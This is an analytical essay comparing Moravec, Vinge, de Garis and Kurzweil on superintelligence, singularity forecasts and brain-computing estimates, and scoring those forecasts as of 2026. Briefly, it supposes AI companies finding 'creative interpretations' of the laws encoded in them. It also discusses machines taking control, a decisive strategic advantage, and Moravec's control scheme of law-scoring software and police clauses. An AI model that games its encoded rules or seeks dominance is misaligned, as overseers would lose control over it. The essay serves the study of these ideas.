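# Machine supremacy and human displacement in the work of Moravec, Vinge, de Garis and Kurzweil

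## Four authors and the question they shared

Between the late 1980s and the early 2000s, four writers argued that machines would overtake humanity, probably within the twenty-first century. Hans Moravec built robots, Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and wrote science fiction, Hugo de Garis worked on hardware he called artificial brains, and Ray Kurzweil invented reading machines and music synthesizers. All four expected human-level machines, which can do about everything a human mind can do, and then superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human across nearly all intellectual work. They also wrote about displacement, in which humans lose their economic role, their political control or their place as the most capable beings, whether or not they die out.

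The four disagreed about how machine supremacy would come about. Moravec expected robot companies to outcompete people and gradually replace them. Vinge expected a sudden, runaway increase in intelligence, de Garis expected a war among humans over whether to build superior machines, and Kurzweil expected humans to merge with their machines.

### The authors and their main texts

Moravec spent most of his career at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. *The Universal Robot* describes a method developed in his laboratory there, by which a robot with sonar and television cameras builds probabilistic maps of its surroundings and plans routes through them. He had the idea of displacement before that work, while still at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), which he wrote there, argued that intelligent machines would have an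 overwhelming edge in space industry, because people need heavy life-support equipment in space and machines do not. Humans might keep up, he wrote, "only by profoundly changing ourselves". His two books on the subject are *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999).

Vinge, at San Diego State University, approached the problem as a novelist. In January 1983 he published a short column in the magazine *Omni*. He calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, and the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry gives it as the earliest citation for the word in this sense. Vinge wrote that once humans create intelligences greater than their own, history reaches a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He added that an author who wants to set a story more than a century ahead therefore needs a nuclear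 war in between, to slow progress enough that the world stays intelligible. Ten years later he developed the column into an argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), where he used "the Singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence appears and existing models of the future stop working.

De Garis, an Australian who moved from theoretical physics into computing, led a project in Kyoto in the 1990s to evolve large neural networks directly in special-purpose hardware. He wrote his first essay on machines vastly more intelligent than humans, "The 21st Century Artilect", in 1989 ("artilect" is his contraction of "artificial intellect"). That was a year after Moravec's *Mind Children* and four years before Vinge's 1993 essay, so his worry dates from the same period as theirs. His book on the subject, *The Artilect War*, came out only in 2005, the same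 year as Kurzweil's best-known book.

Kurzweil became known for machines that recognise patterns, including a 1976 device that read printed text aloud to blind people. He then wrote three books of forecasts: *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which adopted Vinge's term "singularity".

### Two older texts

The word "singularity" was applied to technological progress before the *Omni* column. After the mathematician John von Neumann died in February 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a long obituary for the American Mathematical Society. In the obituary, *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brings to human life. This progress seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs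 could not go on in their familiar form. The metaphor comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving in the ordinary way, as 1/*x* does at zero.

The remark is only that one sentence, and it supports less than later writers have claimed. Ulam did not date the conversation or say which of the two men used the word "singularity". He also put no quotation marks around what was said, although he quoted von Neumann directly in the sentence just before. In a letter to Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) said he had written his first draft in haste to meet a deadline. The obituary is therefore not enough to establish Vinge's claim that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity".

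Vinge noticed that Ulam's passage also doesn't mention intelligent machines. To him, von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered the appearance of superhuman minds the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would get only a glut of technical riches. In a 2001 *Locus* interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he said that he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and looked at precursors when he wrote his 1993 essay. On that account, he seems more likely to have found von Neumann's remark afterwards than to have taken his idea from it. He told *Strange Horizons* that people who think about technical progress run into the problem "for the most part independently".

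I. J. Good's contribution is different in kind, because it is an argument. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, and in 1965 he published a paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Most of it is about brains and meaning. To design such a machine, Good thought, people would first need to understand more about the human brain or human thought, and he offered a theory of how groups of neurons work together. The part that later writers remember takes up only a few sentences:

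1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that humans need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

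Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

Step 3 is close to safe if one grants the definition, because if humans managed to design the machine, a designer far better than humans should be able to improve on it. Step 4 is weaker because it needs a premise that Good left out, namely that improvements don't get harder faster than the designers get better. Suppose that each generation of machines gains half as much over its predecessor as the generation before it did. The gains are then 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and they never add up to more than 2. Machines would still pass humans under this assumption, but their abilities would level off instead of exploding. Good also gives no timescale, and his argument is the same whether a generation takes a week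 or ten years. Finally, the argument covers only what a machine *could* do, so Good would need a further step to show that anyone would tell it to design better machines, or that it would do so unasked.

Step 5 is reassuring only if the proviso about docility holds. Vinge credited Good with capturing "the essence of the runaway" but thought that he had not followed it to its most disturbing consequence. Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. The idea predates Good. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas (Muehlhauser, 2012), quotes Turing in 1951 as expecting that machines, once they could think at all, would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control.

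The four authors relied on this earlier work to different degrees. Vinge quoted both Ulam and Good at length, and Kurzweil quoted both in his 2005 book. De Garis put "the ultra intelligent machine" in the subtitle of his 1989 essay. Moravec argued mainly from the evolution of animal nervous systems and the growth of computing power.

### What they read of each other

Vinge cites *Mind Children* twice in the 1993 essay. He first cites it for the steady improvement of computer hardware, and "based largely on this trend" he expects greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He cites it again for Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the human brain in ten to forty years. Vinge reports that most participants in a 1992 workshop at the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation accepted this estimate. Because Vinge took the hardware trend from Moravec, their forecasts are not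 independent where they agree about dates.

Vinge and Moravec were also among the keynote speakers at Vision-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center held in Westlake, Ohio, on 30 and 31 March 1993. The proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), include Vinge's essay at page 11 and Moravec's "The Universal Robot" at page 35. The copy of *The Universal Robot* (1991) on Moravec's website is dated July 1991, so he was not answering Vinge.

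The transcript of the closing panel shows how many assumptions they shared. The moderator, Geoffrey Landis, asked what purpose in life computers would have once they were smarter than people and came out of factories. Moravec answered that they would compete against each other. Vinge pointed out to the room that Moravec had not said they would compete against *us*, and Moravec agreed that "we are out of the game".

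Later, Moravec's university website in turn carried Vinge's essay, under the title *Technological Singularity*. A site devoted to Kurzweil's writings, Writings by Ray Kurzweil, also has the essay, as *What is the Singularity?*, along with Moravec's *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. Republishing an essay is only weak evidence that it changed anyone's mind, but it shows that these texts reached the same readers.

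### What "machines take over" can mean

The phrase covers at least four outcomes, and any of them can happen without the others.

Unemployment is the mildest form of displacement. Machines do the work, and human labour loses its value, but human governments could remain fully in charge. Vinge treats unemployment as an early symptom, with automation taking over higher and higher level jobs until only a small elite does truly productive work. On the 1993 panel, Moravec described humans as "just retired" in a future where companies have no human staff, from the president down to the factory floor, and their taxes support everyone else.

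Loss of political control means that humans no longer decide what happens to them. This can happen without a machine ruler. One of Vinge's informal reviewers warned him that using technology to raise the intelligence of individual humans would create "a rather sinister elite", in which case most people would lose control to a few others.

A third outcome is loss of rank, in which humans stop being the most intelligent beings around. Good's docile machine would cause only this loss. Humans would fall far behind it in intellect on the day it started working, but they would still give the orders. Even if every step of his argument holds, it establishes only this outcome. Concluding that humans would also lose control requires a further premise about the machines' goals or how people would use them, and concluding that humans would go extinct requires more still.

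Extinction, which Vinge names as one possibility and perhaps not the scariest, could even come before machines surpass humans. In de Garis's scenario, humans fight over whether to build artilects, and the fighting might kill most of humanity before a superior machine exists.

These claims are worth keeping apart because evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. A forecast that robots will do all the work, for example, does not establish who will write the laws.

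Uploading complicates the question of human displacement. It means copying or transferring a human mind into a computer, and it assumes that a program that reproduces the workings of a brain closely enough also reproduces the person. In Moravec's version, a robot surgeon scans the brain layer by layer, replacing each layer with a simulation and removing the tissue, until the whole mind runs on a machine. The surgeon then connects it to a new body.

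### Four points of comparison

The accounts are easiest to compare if one puts the same questions to each of them.

Moravec's robots compete with each other, which assumes that there are many of them and that none has already won. Later writers, especially Nick Bostrom, considered the opposite possibility, that a single AI or the group controlling it could gain a lead large enough to dominate the world if it chose to. Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage.

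*How fast does it happen?* Moravec laid out generations of robots decade by decade, over about half a century. Vinge wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event. The difference matters because people can pass laws, move their savings or change their minds during a change that takes decades, but can do little about one that is over in a week.

Between them, Moravec, Vinge, de Garis and Kurzweil describe several ways machines could displace humans, including commercial competition, machines that improve their own successors, war and voluntary merger. Each account relies on different premises, so an objection can refute one without affecting another.

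Uploading complicates the question of what becomes of humans, because the answer depends partly on who counts as human. In one possible future, every biological human has died out, but billions of minds that began as human ones are running on computers. Moravec wrote in *The Universal Robot* that, depending on one's point of view, the future he forecast is one in which humanity will have produced "a worthy successor" or will have shed some of its inherited limits and turned itself into something new.

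## Dating human-level machines from computing power

All four authors dated the arrival of human-level machines by extending the growth of computing power. The details differ, but the calculation has the same four steps each time:

1. Estimate how many operations a second a computer needs to do the work of a human brain. Call this number *B*.
2. Find how many operations a second a computer does now at some chosen price (*H*), and how many years that number takes to double (*D*).
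3. Hardware then reaches the brain's level after *D* × log₂(*B*/*H*) years.
4. Assume that someone has written the software by then, or writes it soon afterwards.

The logarithm in step 3 makes the date fairly insensitive to errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power. If computing power doubles every two years, an estimate that is ten times too low makes the date less than seven years too early. An error in the doubling time matters more because it changes the whole wait in proportion. The calculation also sets no limit on how far off step 4 could be.

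### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understood it better than any other large circuit in the human nervous system. Some of its cells detect edges and movement, as robot vision programs do. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, compared the retina with these programs and estimated that a computer would need about a billion (10⁹) operations a second to match it. He estimated ten trillion (10¹³) for the whole brain.

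An average supercomputer of 1993 did about 10⁹ operations a second, so hardware had to improve by a factor of 10,000 to match the brain's computing power. Moravec estimated that machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century. At that rate, a 10,000-fold improvement takes 20 × 4/3 years, or about 27, so supercomputers would reach that level around 2020. But a robot can't carry a supercomputer. An ordinary computer of the time did roughly 10⁷ operations a second and would need a millionfold improvement, which takes forty years. Moravec himself claimed only that the hardware would be powerful enough in less than fifty years.

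*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives the full derivation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each carrying the output for one small patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, which gives 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second, Moravec's usual unit). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. *Rise of the Robots* (Moravec, 1999) uses weight instead of volume. The retina's processing circuitry weighs 0.02 grams and the brain 1,500 grams, a ratio of 75,000, and Moravec rounded the result up to the same 10¹⁴.

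Moravec's later estimate of the brain's computing power is ten times his 1993 estimate because he raised the ratio of brain to retina from 10,000 to 100,000. His estimate for the retina didn't change.

The weak point of Moravec's estimate is its extrapolation from the retina to the whole brain. The retina repeats one simple job a million times, and programmers understand that job well enough to write an efficient substitute. Nobody knew whether the rest of the brain's work could be programmed as efficiently. In *Robots, After All*, Moravec (2003) called the step a "risky extrapolation" that would have to serve until something better came along. The estimate allows each neuron only about 1,000 instructions a second, which he admitted is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. It assumes programs that instead reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

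Moravec offered one check on his estimate of the brain's computing power. In 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions for each position, so it would need about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess, or one thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. But this is only a weak test of the estimate, because Moravec had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. If Deep Blue had needed ten times the power, he could have assumed that Kasparov applied a third of his brainpower.

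Other experts of the time disagreed widely with Moravec. At the 1992 workshop that Vinge describes, one minority thought that the largest computers had at least a thousandth of the brain's computing power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, and that the brain might therefore be ten billion times as powerful as those computers. At Moravec's rate of progress, the first group would get a brain-sized supercomputer in about 2012 and the second in about 2059. Vinge thought that if the second group was right, the Singularity could fail to happen, because computer designs would become too complex for people to manage without smarter machines to help, and hardware progress would level off before it reached the brain's power.

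### Counting connections

For step 1, Kurzweil and de Garis instead counted synapses, the connections between neurons. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In *The Artilect War*, a 2008 paper with the same title as his book, de Garis assumed 10,000 connections per neuron and 10 bits a second per connection, which gives 10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 10 = 10¹⁶ bits a second. The two totals are close only because de Garis assumed ten times as many connections, each twenty times slower.

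| Estimate | Method | Operations a second | Date for the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1993 | Retina, scaled up 10,000 times | 10¹³ | Before 2043 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled up 100,000 times | 10¹⁴ | Cheap machines in the 2020s |
| Moravec, 1999 | Retina, scaled up 75,000 times and rounded up | 10¹⁴ | Personal computers in about 2030 to 2040 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Calculations at every synapse | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 machines in 2020 to 2023 |
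| De Garis, 2008 | Bits signalled at every synapse | 10¹⁶ | Supercomputers nearly there in 2008 |

Moravec's estimate differs by a factor of a hundred or more from those of Kurzweil and de Garis, who were estimating a different quantity. Moravec estimated the computing power needed to do the brain's job by whatever method is most efficient on a computer, while Kurzweil and de Garis estimated the power needed to imitate the brain connection by connection. Each could be right about the quantity he estimated. With computers doubling in power every year, a factor of a hundred changes the predicted date by only about seven years or less.

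De Garis was more interested in machines that would surpass the brain. He extrapolated the shrinking of transistors to the point where a single atom stores one bit, which he expected by about 2020. A hand-held object would then store about 10²⁴ bits. If each atom can switch in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), the object could perform 10³⁹ switchings a second, which de Garis gives as roughly 10⁴⁰. His figure is 10²⁴ times the brain's 10¹⁶, and this ratio is the basis for his claim that artilects will have mental capacities "trillions of trillions of times" above the human level. He also imagined an asteroid-sized artilect operating at 10⁵² bits a second.

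But these ratios compare switching rates, which don't measure intelligence. A block of circuits that flips bits at random has the same switching rate as a working computer of the same size and speed. Even a good program can gain little from extra speed. A chess program that tries every legal move must examine about 35 times as many positions to search one half-move further ahead, so running it 10²⁴ times faster lets it search only about fifteen half-moves further. It's also unclear what it would mean for one mind to be a trillion times as intelligent as another, because nobody has a scale of intelligence on which such a ratio makes sense.

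De Garis's own paper contains a counterexample to the idea that enough computing power makes a machine intelligent. He wrote that the top supercomputers of 2008 were close to the brain's bit rate but "far from being intelligent by human standards", and that neuroscientists would first have to work out how brain circuits perform intelligent tasks. We could at best use the 10⁴⁰ figure to estimate how fast such a machine would run an intelligent program, if one existed.

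### The law of accelerating returns

Step 2 requires computing power to keep growing for decades. Moravec argued for this mainly from the historical record. He pointed out that engineers had predicted the end of chip progress in the mid-1970s, and that progress then sped up. Kurzweil offered a general theory, which he called the law of accelerating returns. In this theory, an evolutionary process uses the methods it has already produced to create the next ones, so it gets faster. Engineers, for instance, design new chips on computers that contain the previous chips. As the results become more cost-effective, people also spend more on them, which speeds up the process further.

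Kurzweil accepted that any single technology follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a plateau, but he claimed that a new technology takes over each time. He counted five in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected integrated circuits to plateau by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow. On his chart of 49 machines, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

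He also gave the law a mathematical form. Let *V* be computing power per dollar and *W* the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to *V*. Then

d*W*/d*t* = *kW*,

and both quantities grow exponentially. To make the growth rate itself rise, he added spending on computers, which also grows exponentially, so that

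d*W*/d*t* = *k*e^(*at*) *W*, which gives *W* = *W*₀ exp[(*k*/*a*)(e^(*at*) − 1)].

This is a double exponential, an exponential with another exponential inside it. (Kurzweil made a slip here. The solution he printed simplifies to an exponential of *t*², which grows more slowly in the long run. The curve that he fitted to his data is a real double exponential, so his dates don't depend on the slip.)

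The exponential depends almost entirely on the first assumption. If further improvements get harder to find, so that computing power rises only with the square root of knowledge, the same equations without the growth in spending make computing power rise in a straight line. Whether the exponential holds is therefore a question about chips and engineering, and the only evidence Kurzweil could offer on that was the historical chart, with its four past shifts from one technology to the next.

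The chart also changes its unit in 2000, from ordinary calculations to simpler "neural net connection" calculations, which Kurzweil took to be at least a hundred times cheaper. He noted that this brought his dates forward by about six years. Without the change, his date for a $1,000 computer to match the brain would have been closer to 2029 than 2023. In a 2005 appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he lowered his estimate for the brain to 10¹⁶ but kept the 2023 date.

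Kurzweil used a similar calculation to date the Singularity to 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs it. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend $10¹² a year on computing. Each year's new machines would therefore add 10²⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, each year's production would be a billion times greater. This reasoning has the same flaw as de Garis's ratio, since a billion times the calculations need not mean a billion times the intelligence.

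### Four generations of robots

Moravec's view of where the software would come from followed from a puzzle in his own field, which was that machines were much better at reasoning than at seeing and handling objects. By 1965 programs could prove theorems in logic and solve calculus problems about as well as a college freshman. When researchers connected computers to cameras and arms in the early 1970s, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks and often failed, which was much worse than a six-month-old baby could do. The gap remained in 1993, when two desk-sized computers from Carnegie Mellon played chess at grandmaster level but needed a person to type in the moves, because a machine that could find and move real pieces would have been complicated and unreliable.

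Moravec concluded that reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting, a claim researchers now call Moravec's paradox. He argued that people assume the opposite for evolutionary reasons. Human ancestors depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Everyone can do these things, so nobody is impressed by them. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are bad at it in absolute terms, but until recently they had nothing better to compare themselves with.

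So he proposed to build intelligence from the bottom up, in roughly the order in which animals evolved it. He set out four generations of "universal robot", each ten years long:

| Generation | 1993 forecast | 1999 revision | 2003 revision | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010, 1,000 MIPS | 2010, 5,000 MIPS | 2020, 10,000 MIPS | General perception, handling and movement |
| Second | 2010–2020, 30,000 MIPS | 100,000 MIPS | By about 2033, 300,000 MIPS | Learning on the job |
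| Third | 2020–2030, 1 million MIPS | 5 million MIPS | By about 2043, 10 million MIPS | Simulating the world |
| Fourth | 2030–2040, 3 million MIPS | 2040, 100 million MIPS | By about 2053, 300 million MIPS | Reasoning |

A first-generation robot can get around a building and handle everyday objects, but it follows its program rigidly. Moravec wrote that it has "the personality of a washing machine". If the kitchen is too cramped for one of the steps, the owner has to rearrange it or get new software. A second-generation robot has programs that reward some results, such as keeping the batteries charged, and punish others, such as breaking something, so it finds its own solution after a few false starts.

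A third-generation robot keeps a running simulation of itself and its surroundings and rehearses a new task there many times before trying it, so it makes its mistakes in the simulation. If the simulation includes other robots and people, the robot can also watch somebody do a job and copy it. The fourth generation adds a reasoning program that works on this simulation. Moravec's example is a robot that hears that the water is running in the bathtub. It adds the water to its model of the house, sees the tub in the model overflow a little later, and goes to turn off the tap. He expected robots to understand language at this stage, and more deeply than a program that defines words only by other words.

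From the start, the computing power Moravec assigned to these robots only loosely matched his estimates of what a brain needed. In 1993 he gave the human-class fourth generation 3 million MIPS, less than a third of his estimate for the brain at the time. By 2003 he gave it 300 million, three times his newer, higher estimate. He also moved the first generation from 2000–2010 to 2020, even though computers had improved faster over that decade than he had assumed in 1993.

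### Is software the real limit?

The obvious objection to these forecasts is that fast computers still need the right software. Kurzweil agreed that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient", and in the Edge interview *The Singularity* he called the software forecast more controversial than the hardware one. His main answer was that scientists could scan the brain in ever finer detail and copy its design.

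Vinge built a delay into his forecast for the same reason. He thought developing the software would take many false starts, so machines would reach human level only after the hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. Charles Platt, another science fiction writer, had complained that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising success within thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

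Moravec replied that AI had disappointed people because researchers never had the computers that everyone assumed they had. Between 1960 and 1990 general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second), less than the brain of an insect. A machine that fast cost millions of dollars in the early 1960s, but by the mid-1980s a $10,000 workstation could match it. Because budgets shrank and research groups multiplied, the field used these gains to buy more computers at lower prices, not more powerful ones. After 1990 the power available to each program began to double every year, and it reached 500 MIPS by 1998.

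Several of Moravec's examples fit the view that progress in AI depended on computing power. Programs that read printed text used hand-built detectors for the parts of letters when computers ran at 10 MIPS, and learned typefaces from examples once computers passed 100 MIPS. In 1996 the program EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS, and would have needed nearly five years on the previous generation's 1-MIPS machines. Computer chess is the best example. Companies wanted publicity and lent chess programmers their largest machines, so chess programs improved steadily through the decades when the rest of AI seemed stuck.

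But Moravec's examples don't separate hardware from ideas as cleanly as he needed. By his own account, chess also took "a handful of good ideas". In 1992 his laboratory found tricks that cut the computation needed for three-dimensional mapping a hundredfold, equal to about thirteen years of hardware progress if hardware improves a thousandfold every twenty years. The safest reading is that researchers can't discover which ideas work until they have machines fast enough to test them. If so, hardware sets the earliest possible date, but the actual date may be much later.

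Moravec also said he would be proved wrong if robots still lacked some animal or human skill after they had enough computing power to match a whole brain.

### How the forecasts stand in late 2026

Moravec's hardware forecasts were more accurate than Kurzweil's. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicted that desktop computers in 2019 would perform 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a blog post, compares that forecast with an Apple desktop that cost over $10,000 and performed about 1.1 × 10¹³. The post gives the shortfall as about a thousandfold, though these figures put it nearer 1,800. One expensive desktop is a crude test, but a fairer choice of machine wouldn't close a gap of that size.

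In 1998 Moravec forecast that home computers would reach 10¹⁴ instructions a second before 2030, with the "brain" costing about $1,000. In January 2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 5090, a graphics card that lists at $1,999 and performs about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second. Consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so this is very close to his forecast. However, the card needs a computer around it, and it reaches that speed only when it does thousands of similar calculations at once, whereas Moravec was rating general-purpose machines.

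The comparison also shows that both men's growth rates were too high. Moravec notes in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that his laboratory used a 1,000-MIPS Macintosh in 2000. The graphics card, 25 years later, is 100,000 times as powerful, which means that computing power doubled about every eighteen months. Both authors had seen it double every year in the late 1990s. If that had continued, it would have grown by a factor of over 30 million, enough to reach Kurzweil's brain estimate as well. Kurzweil's law requires the doubling time to keep shrinking, but on these figures it has lengthened.

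Kurzweil published so many dated predictions that other people have been able to score them in bulk. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he rated 89 of his 108 predictions for 2009 "entirely correct" and another 13 "essentially correct", or 94% in all. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, organised an independent check. He also co-wrote *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), which used Kurzweil's predictions as one of five case studies.

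Armstrong broke Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers recruited online assessed them, each working through the list in a different random order (*Assessing Kurzweil*). They judged slightly under a third of the statements true, about a third false, and the rest somewhere between. Armstrong, in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, considered this pretty good for forecasts made ten years ahead. He repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 predictions and 34 assessors, who rated more than half of the predictions strongly wrong. Forecasts about virtual reality accounted for many of the errors, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, though Armstrong suspected that most people's 1999 predictions would have been much worse.

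These percentages are hard to interpret, as commenters on *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out. Some of the correct predictions are trivial. Kurzweil wrongly predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel, but his added statement that local roads would still be mostly conventional counted as a success. Many of the predictions are also correlated, and nobody has scored a comparable set by another forecaster from 1999. One commenter observed that Kurzweil's software forecasts, such as everyday use of speech recognition and translation, had done better than his hardware forecasts, such as carbon nanotube chips. If the software objection were the only problem with his forecasts, one would expect the opposite.

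Shops now sell the small vacuum cleaner that Moravec imagined, which learns its way around the home and returns to a dock to recharge. He expected it to lead quickly to machines with arms that dust, scrub and tidy up, and then, by 2010 or 2020, to a universal robot that could do almost any simple chore. Companies are working on such robots, but as of October 2026 households don't ordinarily own them. A lack of computing power can't fully explain the delay, because he thought 5,000 to 10,000 MIPS would be enough for the first generation, and ordinary laptops passed that level well before 2020. This is the clearest failure of his claim that ability follows hardware. It doesn't yet refute the claim in the way he described, because whole-brain computing power has been affordable for only a year or two, even on his own estimate.

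AI systems without bodies are well ahead of Moravec's timetable. He assigned language and general reasoning to the fourth generation, in the 2030s, after robots had mastered perception, movement and a physical model of the world. The strongest AI systems already converse fluently, write working software and prove new mathematical results. They learned to talk and reason largely from text, before any robot could reliably clear a table.

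Moravec was right that handling objects is harder than it looks, but wrong about the route to reasoning. His 1998 comparison of human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding came closer to what happened. He put arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computers have acquired these abilities in roughly that order, except that they acquired conversation, a large part of social interaction, well before manual skill.

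Modern AI is also the best support for Moravec's reply about hardware, though in a way he had thought unlikely. He doubted that anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to develop one artificial human when ordinary humans are plentiful and cheap. AI companies now spend far more than that to train a single model. This pays because they can copy the trained model for millions of users. Moravec had pointed out that machines can learn on big computers and then be copied onto small ones.

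Vinge's window has a little over four years left. There is no general agreement that any machine has surpassed humans in all areas, so his forecast remains unresolved. He also expected software to lag behind hardware, which seems right so far. Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ in 2005, well over a decade before machines could hold a general conversation.

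## Moravec's account of replacement through economic competition

Moravec's *The Age of Robots* describes four generations of robots, then how machines could displace people without rebelling once companies can buy robots as capable as people. In this account, people lose their jobs in the early decades of this century but keep political control through the years around 2050. After 2100, the most capable machines live in space and grow faster than anything on Earth, until they may want Earth's matter for themselves.

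### Pensions from birth

Industrial machinery put millions of home workers out of a job, and Moravec thought that shorter hours did much to solve the problem. As labourers' hours gradually halved, factories needed more workers and wages rose. Shorter hours can't solve the problem if robots do almost all work better and more cheaply, because the average working day would have to fall to nearly zero.

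Moravec argued that if robots grew the food and made the goods, people who earned a living by entertaining each other would eventually run out of money. Musicians can buy bread today because farm and factory workers buy concert tickets, which robots would not do. Once no humans worked in the basic industries, money would flow into those industries and not return. In the extreme case, robots would fill warehouses with goods that nobody could afford.

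Shareholders would still have an income, because a company can replace its workers but not its owners. Moravec compared this to feudal society, with robots as the serfs, shareholders as the lords, and everyone else selling services to the lords. He didn't expect this arrangement to last in a democracy, since the majority would vote to change it. James Albus, who ran the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, had suggested giving every citizen shares in trusts that own automated industries. Moravec himself proposed extending Social Security, the American state pension. The government would tax robot companies, pay the money out as pensions, and gradually lower the retirement age to birth. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Blair asked about labour-saving technology, and Moravec answered that redistribution was the only solution, "despite my free-market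 reflexes".

Moravec was cheerful about life without work. He argued that humans are well prepared for leisure because hunter-gatherers could provide for several days with an afternoon of fishing or berry picking. Platt (1998), in *Redundancy Has Its Virtues*, found the same argument in *Robot*. Moravec's modern examples were the rich Gulf states, where oil money pays for citizens' health care and schooling and foreigners do much of the work, and Switzerland, which he considered prosperous, stable and not very flamboyant. These examples support the claim that people can live contentedly without struggling for a living, but they are weaker evidence about life with robots, because the foreign workers in the Gulf are no cleverer than their employers, who can send them home.

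### Laws inside the company

A fully automated company has no directors to fine or imprison, but Moravec thought existing law could handle it. The law already lets a corporation own property and sign contracts as if it were a person, but gives it no right to life, so competitors can ruin it and courts can dissolve it. Robot companies would earn most of their money from human customers, and taxes would be their biggest expense. Human voters would set the taxes, and robots would not be allowed to vote. Moravec had few qualms about keeping superior minds in this position. He reasoned that enslaving humans takes force because they have inherited needs of their own, but engineers can build a robot that enjoys serving.

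Moravec wanted most of the control over a company to come from its own software, though voters could also punish it for breaking the law. Powerful reasoning programs would predict the outcomes of each possible plan. Much simpler programs would then score those outcomes as good or bad, and the scores would determine what the company wants. Voters would require the scoring programs to include the law, perhaps all of corporate law plus human rights, with weights to settle conflicts between rules. The reasoning programs might discover a profitable fraud, but the company would have no desire to commit it. Moravec compared this to the Three Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction, which make robots protect and obey people. He expected companies to find some "creative interpretations", so people would have to adjust the laws for a while.

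Some companies would go wrong anyway, through accidents, unforeseen interactions or human malice. Moravec therefore added police clauses, which oblige law-abiding companies to suppress an outlaw together, by refusing to deal with it or by force. This works only if the outlaw is weaker than all the others combined. Antitrust rules would help ensure this by limiting collusion and making overgrown companies split into competing ones. Moravec expected many superintelligences and wanted the law to stop any one from becoming dominant. The two safeguards conflict slightly, since companies have to join forces against outlaws without colluding on anything else.

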